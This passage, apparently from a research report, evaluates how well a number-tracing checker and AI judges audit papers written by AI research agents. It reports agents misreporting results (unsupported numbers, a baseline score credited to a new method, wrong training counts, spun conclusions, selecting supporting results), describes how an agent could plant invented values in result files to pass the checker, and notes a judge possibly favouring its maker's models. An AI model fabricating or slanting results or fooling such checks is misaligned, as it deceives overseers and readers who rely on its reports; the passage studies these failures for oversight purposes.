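0.34π / (0.34π + 0.04(1 − π)).

This gives 95% for π = 0.69 but only 78% for π = 0.3, so a certificate gives less assurance in a bad paper than in a good one.

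The decoys also raise a doubt about the "four in five" figure. About 87% of the extra decoys matched some number in the files, or 72% when the bulk data was excluded. If agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, and these matched as often as the decoys did, 38 to 46 of them would have matched by coincidence. The annotators found 47 matches. Some cases do look like misattribution, such as a baseline's score of 0.9992 reported as the new method's. But another paper gave an overhead multiplier of 1.57, and the matching entry was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds, which may be a coincidence. The labels show that most unsupported numbers have a match in the files, but not that the agent took them from there.

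### Why "not verified" does not mean "false"

The checker certifies only 23% of the numbers that report results, and a supervisor who treated the rest as false would be wrong about most of them. In the papers set aside for testing, the annotators could trace 19 of 31 uncertified numbers, or 57% after weighting. In the papers used for development, they could trace 72%.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues looked at 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. In 13 cases, the checker found the right entry but the score fell just short, typically because the sentence reported several numbers. In six, neighbouring values matched equally well. In the other 18, a different entry, often a line in a log, scored higher. These failures come from sentences with several numbers and from vague file labels, so they are little evidence of whether the agent was honest.

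A language model can find many of the missing sources. Given the same evidence as the annotators, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven of the unsupported ones. When both accepted a number, they were right in 51 of 52 cases. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the checker certify what it can and using the model to sort the rest for human review.

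They also ran the checker on the whole benchmark. It finished on 102 of the 135 submissions, including three that had no numbers to check. The 33 left out were mostly those with the largest files. On average, the checker certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. Astra's figure comes from only four papers.

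Differences in how traceable the agents' numbers are can't fully explain this gap. Alfaqeeh and colleagues interpret it that way because the checker found about half of the traceable numbers in the labelled sample for both Sol and the other agents. But a checker that finds only half of an agent's traceable numbers could not certify 63%, let alone 76%, of all that agent's numbers. The labelled sample deliberately included about the same proportion of certified numbers from each paper, which would hide a real difference between agents. The two OpenAI agents probably also label their files in a way that the checker reads more easily.

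The benchmark's judge rated Claude Opus 5.5's papers almost as highly as Sol's, but the checker certified only 14% of their numbers. The judge applied about 2.4 traceability criteria per paper, so it may have checked only a few correct headline figures. When the team examined 14 of the uncertified numbers, some were traceable, and others had apparently been calculated by the agent while writing and never saved.

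### A second judge

Alfaqeeh and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to regrade 30 of the papers, with the same instructions and criteria as GPT-6 Astra. Opus passed 12 of them on integrity, compared with Astra's six. The two judges disagreed about eight papers, seven of which Opus passed and Astra failed.

Each judge gave nearly the same verdicts when it graded a paper again, so their disagreements seem to come from different standards. Nobody has had human experts settle these disagreements, so the true number of sound papers could be nearer to either count, or higher or lower than both.

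The new judge marked fewer criteria as failed for every developer's agents, but the difference was largest for Anthropic's, at 8.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for OpenAI's. This would fit each judge favouring its own company's models, but with 30 papers it could also be chance (p = 0.26 for a difference between the three groups of developers). The judges also ran in different software, which may account for part of the gap.

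The original judge's verdicts suggest that it rarely detects selective reporting. Papers failed 52% of its checks on whether the text matched the code, with errors such as claiming 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten random seeds when the agent had run nine. They failed only 5% of its checks for selective reporting. The agents may seldom have left results out, but nearly all the submissions also had gaps in their records, which would have hidden omissions from the judge.

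### What the records leave out

An agent can follow its plan exactly, report every run and get every number right in an experiment that was never worth doing. Noticing this requires someone who understands the research question. In Kirgis and colleagues' personas project, for example, every word count could be traceable and the measure could still be circular.

A slanted conclusion also passes a record check if its numbers are right. The spun write-up of the deception tests would pass, because all its figures were correct. A dated plan helps here only if it defines what result would count as success and someone enforces it. In the immigration experiment, such rules did not stop Claude Code from declaring support when it was told to select supporting results.

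The checks also cannot recover work that was never recorded. An agent may overwrite a file, work out a figure without running code, or try an idea on a machine that nobody logs. It could also write an invented value into a result file under a suitable label, and the checker would certify it because it assumes the files are accurate. Lee and colleagues' audit suggests that this is currently rare. A log outside the agent's control would show whether a program had produced the file, and rerunning the experiment would test the value.

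Even a full record may not be enough to catch deliberate deception. The human auditors whom Shenoy and colleagues tested had complete transcripts and still did not do significantly better than chance.
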